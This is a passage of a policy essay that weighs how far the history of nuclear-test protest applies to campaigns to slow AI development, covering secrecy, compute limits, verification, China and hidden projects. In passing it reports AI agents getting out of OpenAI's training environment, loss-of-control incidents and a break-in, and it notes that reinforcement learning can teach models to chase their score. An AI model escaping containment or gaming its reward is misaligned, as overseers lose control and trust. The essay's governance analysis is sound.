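A company can keep a model internal without concealing it. OpenAI announced that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. The companies say they hold models back for safety, and there is no sign that they do it to avoid protesters.

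Even so, outsiders mostly know only what the companies choose to tell them about these models. OpenAI's account of its safety process says that employees use a model for practical work before its public release. A campaign that stopped only public releases would still allow this internal use, including the use of AI to build better AI, which worried Amodei most. The November proposals cover internal use, and evaluators working inside the companies would give outsiders a better view of it. So far, public pressure in 2026 has pushed towards more openness about internal use.

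The government has restricted access to AI too. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* gives two apparent reasons: officials worried that these abilities would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. Neither reason involves public opposition. The White House had no specific legal power to insist, so Anthropic could in theory have refused. The press soon found out about the request.

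OpenAI has moved its most advanced training into a more closed environment, cut off from the live internet, because its agents had got out. The company published an explanation of the move.

In the AI industry, secrecy and public opposition are most closely linked over data centres. In Harwood, construction began less than a month after residents first heard of the project, and voters elsewhere also complained that companies built with little transparency. In these cases the secrecy came first and helped cause the opposition. Developers may have kept quiet because they expected people to object, but ordinary commercial secrecy would explain it just as well.

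## How far does the nuclear record carry over to AI?

The campaign against nuclear testing won its clearest victory against open-air tests, which other countries could detect from outside the tester's borders. AI development has no close equivalent, so that victory will be hard to repeat. But AI campaigners have some advantages that anti-nuclear campaigners lacked. Private companies build the most powerful models, and they need customers, investors and staff who could all go elsewhere.

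### What researchers take from the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early handling of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Public protest is not one of Hatz's categories, and these researchers have mostly asked what governments might agree to rather than what voters could make them do.

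Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, while a nuclear weapon has only one. AI is also software, which is hard to detect, and it changes quickly. Private companies lead the work, and people disagree about how dangerous it is, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima had made the danger of nuclear weapons clear by 1945.

Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful. It gives researchers a vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted "mutual assured destruction" into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on data centres and other AI infrastructure deters any country from racing to dominate with superintelligence. Researchers can also use the comparison to avoid repeating plans that failed. Boudreaux and colleagues think that an AI treaty which locked in one country's lead would look as unfair to its rivals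 as the Baruch Plan did to Moscow. These are good reasons to borrow ideas from nuclear history, but it can only help predict the effects of protest against AI if the conditions that made nuclear protest work or fail are present again.

In Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the bomb led people to consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme, such as handing the technology to an international body. That period ended three years before the Bravo test. By the time mass protest began, governments were no longer seriously considering giving up the bomb, and the protesters got something much narrower.

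In the autumn of 2026, public distrust of AI has coincided with unusual openness among company leaders. This may be a better opportunity than campaigners had in the 1950s. But we can't tell from one historical case how long such a period lasts, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn about relying on a single case.

### Harrison's estimates

Harrison tried to answer the question about protest directly. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had argued that AI will spread because technologies like electricity and the printing press always do in the end. Harrison replied that these are the wrong comparisons, because individual tinkerers developed many of those technologies without giant companies or an arms race behind them.

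He chose cases by two sets of criteria. One concerns what drives development: who is building the technology, and how much scientific, strategic, commercial and public value it has. The other concerns why people want to restrain it, including whether they fear a catastrophe, whether a "warning shot" has already shown the danger, and what the public would give up. He then estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of each outcome. These are some of the results:

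| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Britain adopts specific climate targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Harvard cancels SCoPEx, an experiment in cooling the planet | 30–60 |
| Europe stops approving genetically modified crops in the late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze in the 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
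| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

The Swedish range runs from protest making practically no difference to protest deciding the outcome in about 15 of 100 reruns of history. That range could include the view of almost anyone who has studied Sweden.

These are guesses, as Harrison acknowledges. He spent two to five hours on each case (two to four, according to another passage), and he discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. The haste shows in the Swedish case, where he writes that most Swedes favoured the bomb in the 1950s and that Sweden could build one by the end of the decade. In fact, only 40% favoured it in 1957, and Sweden never had the plutonium.

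Harrison's choice of cases is a bigger problem. He looked for technologies where protest might have made a difference, so his list leaves out failures like the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Swiss vote of 1962. A list of possible successes can show that protest sometimes works against powerful interests, but not how often, which is what someone deciding whether to join an AI protest would want to know.

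### Genetically modified crops

Harrison's best alternative to the nuclear comparison is genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe. As with AI, large companies expected large profits, and there had been no disaster. Yet Harrison found that public opinion turned against GM crops within about three years, and by 1999 Europe had in effect stopped approving new ones. In Britain, opposition rose from 33% to 51% between 1996 and 1999.

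Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep set off European opposition to GM crops, though neither had anything to do with them. Campaigners talked less about risk than about injustice, and they singled out particular companies, above all Monsanto. The company spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign but failed to overcome the opposition.

All this looks more like AI in 2026 than anything in the nuclear record does. But GM food offered shoppers very little, so supermarkets could drop it without annoying many of them. No government thought its national security depended on it, either. And although the protesters kept GM food out of one market, they did not stop its development. Europe now grows only about 0.05% of the world's GM crops because farmers elsewhere carried on planting them. A similar success with AI might leave Europeans unable to buy the newest models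 while American companies went on training them.

### Would people see the harm?

Fallout came directly from the weapons tests that campaigners wanted to stop, and it gave them physical evidence that anyone could collect, including strontium in children's teeth. The most visible harms of AI come from data centres rather than from the models themselves.

The harm that worries AI researchers most, a loss of control over very capable systems, is still mostly a prediction. Harrison wrote in 2023 that AI had not yet had a warning shot. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 probably counts as one, and it changed what company leaders said. But it happened inside computer systems and injured nobody, so it gave the public much less to be angry about than the *Lucky Dragon* did.

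This makes AI development harder to campaign against than nuclear testing was, though the GM campaign is a reason not to be too sure of that. Campaigners who rely on anger about data centres could also lose support once companies fix the local problems, as the anti-nuclear movement did when fallout declined after 1963.

### What exactly would a ban forbid?

A nuclear explosion is a distinct event, and people could recognise the 1954 Bravo test as one without a definition. AI development can be harder to identify because a company may use the same chips to train a new model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, and a safety experiment can look much like an experiment to make models more capable.

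Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which work counts as improving AI models, so that a law or a voluntary promise could limit the computing power that companies spend on it. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be simple and hard to cheat, but would also restrict safety research and outsiders' access to the models. Their narrower definition deliberately counts some harmless work as improvement, because they think missing dangerous work would be worse. They don't think a perfect definition is feasible.

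In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing limits on "pretraining loss" instead. This number measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that this one ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

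| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 was the more capable model.

### A substitute that lets the work continue

According to IT之家, Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining could push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. This shift would be the closest parallel in AI to moving nuclear tests underground, since companies would keep making their models more capable by a method the rules allowed.

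Reasoning training might be an inexpensive substitute, unlike underground nuclear tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the reasoning training for one version of o1 probably took less than a tenth of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4o.

A more serious difference is that a clumsy limit on AI could move the work into a more dangerous form, whereas underground nuclear tests released less fallout than the ones they replaced. Developers might turn to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase its score instead of doing what they intended if the rewards are badly designed. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to help build the next. That is probably sensible, but it would be much harder to sum up in a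 protest slogan than a ban on nuclear tests.

### Who could check?

Training a model leaves nothing like the radioactive debris that let countries check the 1963 test ban without inspectors. Several of the researchers in Hatz's review therefore favour tracking advanced chips, much as inspectors track uranium, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. Baker thinks this could make checking an AI treaty about as manageable as checking past nuclear ones. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but they note that chips are harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that anyone who obtains a finished model's files can copy them.

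*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work and publish the share that goes into making models more capable. In its example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that further auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That estimate deserves some scepticism, because clever people with a lot of money at stake would be trying to defeat the system.

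Outsiders currently see what AI companies let them see. Anthropic admits in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". It now proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much access an outsider can get and the limits of that access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

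Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its next big training run or will see the delayed one. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had also reported a delay to investors in a share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

The difficulty of detecting violations is a serious obstacle to an AI treaty with China, but a much smaller one to a domestic limit on American companies. American law can compel those companies to open their records, while Washington could never compel the Soviet Union to admit inspectors.

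### Companies instead of governments

In the 1950s, Americans who objected to the bomb had to persuade the same government that was building it. AI companies can be sued or boycotted, and a government that doesn't own them can tax and regulate them. There are also few of them to watch. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of a leading model in the billions of dollars and says only five companies have been able to spend that much.

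Staff at AI companies also have more power than weapons scientists had. Khrushchev could overrule Sakharov, but a leading AI researcher can resign and soon be working for a competitor. Fortune (2026) reports that by early September 2026 some people in the industry saw recent training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI as a direct result of the employees' open letter. Loss-of-control incidents at the companies probably contributed at least as much to the pauses.

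On balance, private ownership makes restraint easier. The main reason to doubt this is that an AI company that holds back a model gives up sales and may lose its place to a competitor, whereas the AEC lost no customers when it stopped testing. Harrison notes that the planet-cooling experiments that protesters stopped were university projects, and that universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have already invested billions. He also describes how the chemical company DuPont came to support a treaty against CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, when it saw that it could profit from selling replacements. AI companies have no obvious replacement to sell.

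### What voters would give up

The only benefit nuclear tests offered voters was a promise of greater safety, whereas AI helps many voters with their work or homework. People who use AI every day also tend to fear it less. A ban on using AI would therefore meet resistance that the ban on atmospheric tests did not.

A limit on training new models is different, because everyone could keep the models they already have. Voters would lose only improvements they haven't seen yet. Public opinion did more to restrain the use of nuclear weapons than their development, but it could do the reverse for AI, since people who like using today's models may still be willing to slow down whatever comes next.

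### The race with China

Rivalry with the Soviet Union was the main reason Americans gave for continuing to test nuclear weapons, and rivalry with China is now the main reason given for continuing to develop AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

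Eisenhower's scientists argued in 1958 that a halt to nuclear testing would preserve the American lead. The same argument works for AI only if China halts too, and China shows little sign of doing so. Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, telling a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first, though he would limit systems that could change their own goals. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a way to report AI accidents to each other, but they have not yet defined what counts as an accident.

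ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would not necessarily hand China the lead. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They train on the answers of American models, buy the same training materials later at a lower price, and adopt methods that others have already proved. If the Americans slowed down, the Chinese would have less to copy. The leading American companies also have about 16 times as much computing power.

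The exact numbers are uncertain, because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they gain from copying, and they might invent more if they had to. But the basic argument is convincing for a slowdown of some months. The nuclear race was different, because although Soviet designers used American secrets early on, by the mid-1950s they had a working hydrogen bomb and could have continued without more help. So for now, rivalry is a somewhat weaker reason to reject a short pause in AI than it was to reject a halt in nuclear testing, though it remains a strong reason to reject a long pause.

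### Would restrictions drive AI abroad or underground?

Opponents of a pause often argue that it would push AI research into secrecy, or into countries with looser rules, where safety researchers would have less influence over it. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, also worries about work advancing abroad. Others think a pause would bind only private companies, so secret military projects would overtake them within a few years. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that small projects could escape the monitoring that an international agreement would depend on.

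Supporters of restrictions usually reply that any project large enough to matter would be impossible to hide. They add that a hidden laboratory can't advertise for staff or sell its model to the public, and that its researchers can't build on the unpublished discoveries of other hidden laboratories.

Harrison's account of the planet-cooling experiments gives a small real example of work turning up abroad and in secret, though the protests may not have caused this. Protest had helped to stop the two most prominent university projects. An American start-up then released particles from balloons in Mexico, which banned such experiments in January 2023, and an independent researcher carried out secret releases in Britain in 2021 and 2022. This work was far less useful than the projects that had stopped. The start-up released less than ten grams of sulphur per flight, and the researcher in Britain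 used equipment that cost less than $1,000 and did not try to measure the effect on the atmosphere.

Frontier AI would be much harder to run on that scale, but perhaps not as hard as most people had assumed. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's article of 4 December 2026 disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many took considerably fewer. backslashN adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

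A rough calculation gives a sense of the size. An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. To finish in 100 days, a project would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 29,000 chips

With cooling, these chips would use some 40 megawatts, about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. Electricity companies, or analysts studying satellite images, might well notice a new industrial site that large. But Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so the project would need only about one 700th of the total. It would be easier to hide among legitimate work in an existing data centre than in a building of its own.

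backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on tracking computing power. Vladimir Nesov, another user of the forum, replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, and that the strongest ones may have needed more. On his guess, even with the latest methods, matching Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations.

Reaching the frontier also takes more computing power than a single training run. Companies use a great deal of it on experiments to find a method that works before they commit to a long run, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains. A hidden project would need computing power for such experiments too, unless it could copy a known method, in which case it would need little more than the final run. The first reply to the underground argument is therefore fairly strong for projects that try to lead, but much weaker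 for projects willing to stay a year or so behind.

Rules based only on the size of a training run can also miss capable models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anthropic now wants the threshold lowered to 10²⁵, which would cover more of its own models. By the earlier calculation, a run of that size needs only about 2,900 chips.

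According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. METR's best guess was that AI itself was speeding up the research. But AI that does research still needs chips, so an audit of everything a company's chips do, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, could catch work that a limit on single training runs would miss.

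The argument that secrecy is bad for business applies well to private companies, which have to recover billions of dollars from customers and are unlikely to find investors for a product that nobody may know about. The argument is weak for governments, because a state can pay for a secret laboratory out of taxes, as the United States did during the Second World War, and recruit scientists by appealing to their patriotism. A state might also learn a lot from other projects. In Hatz's summary, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even from an AI project with wartime security.

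So the underground work most worth worrying about is a government project, and American secrecy in the late 1940s suggests that a government might start one whether or not anyone protested.
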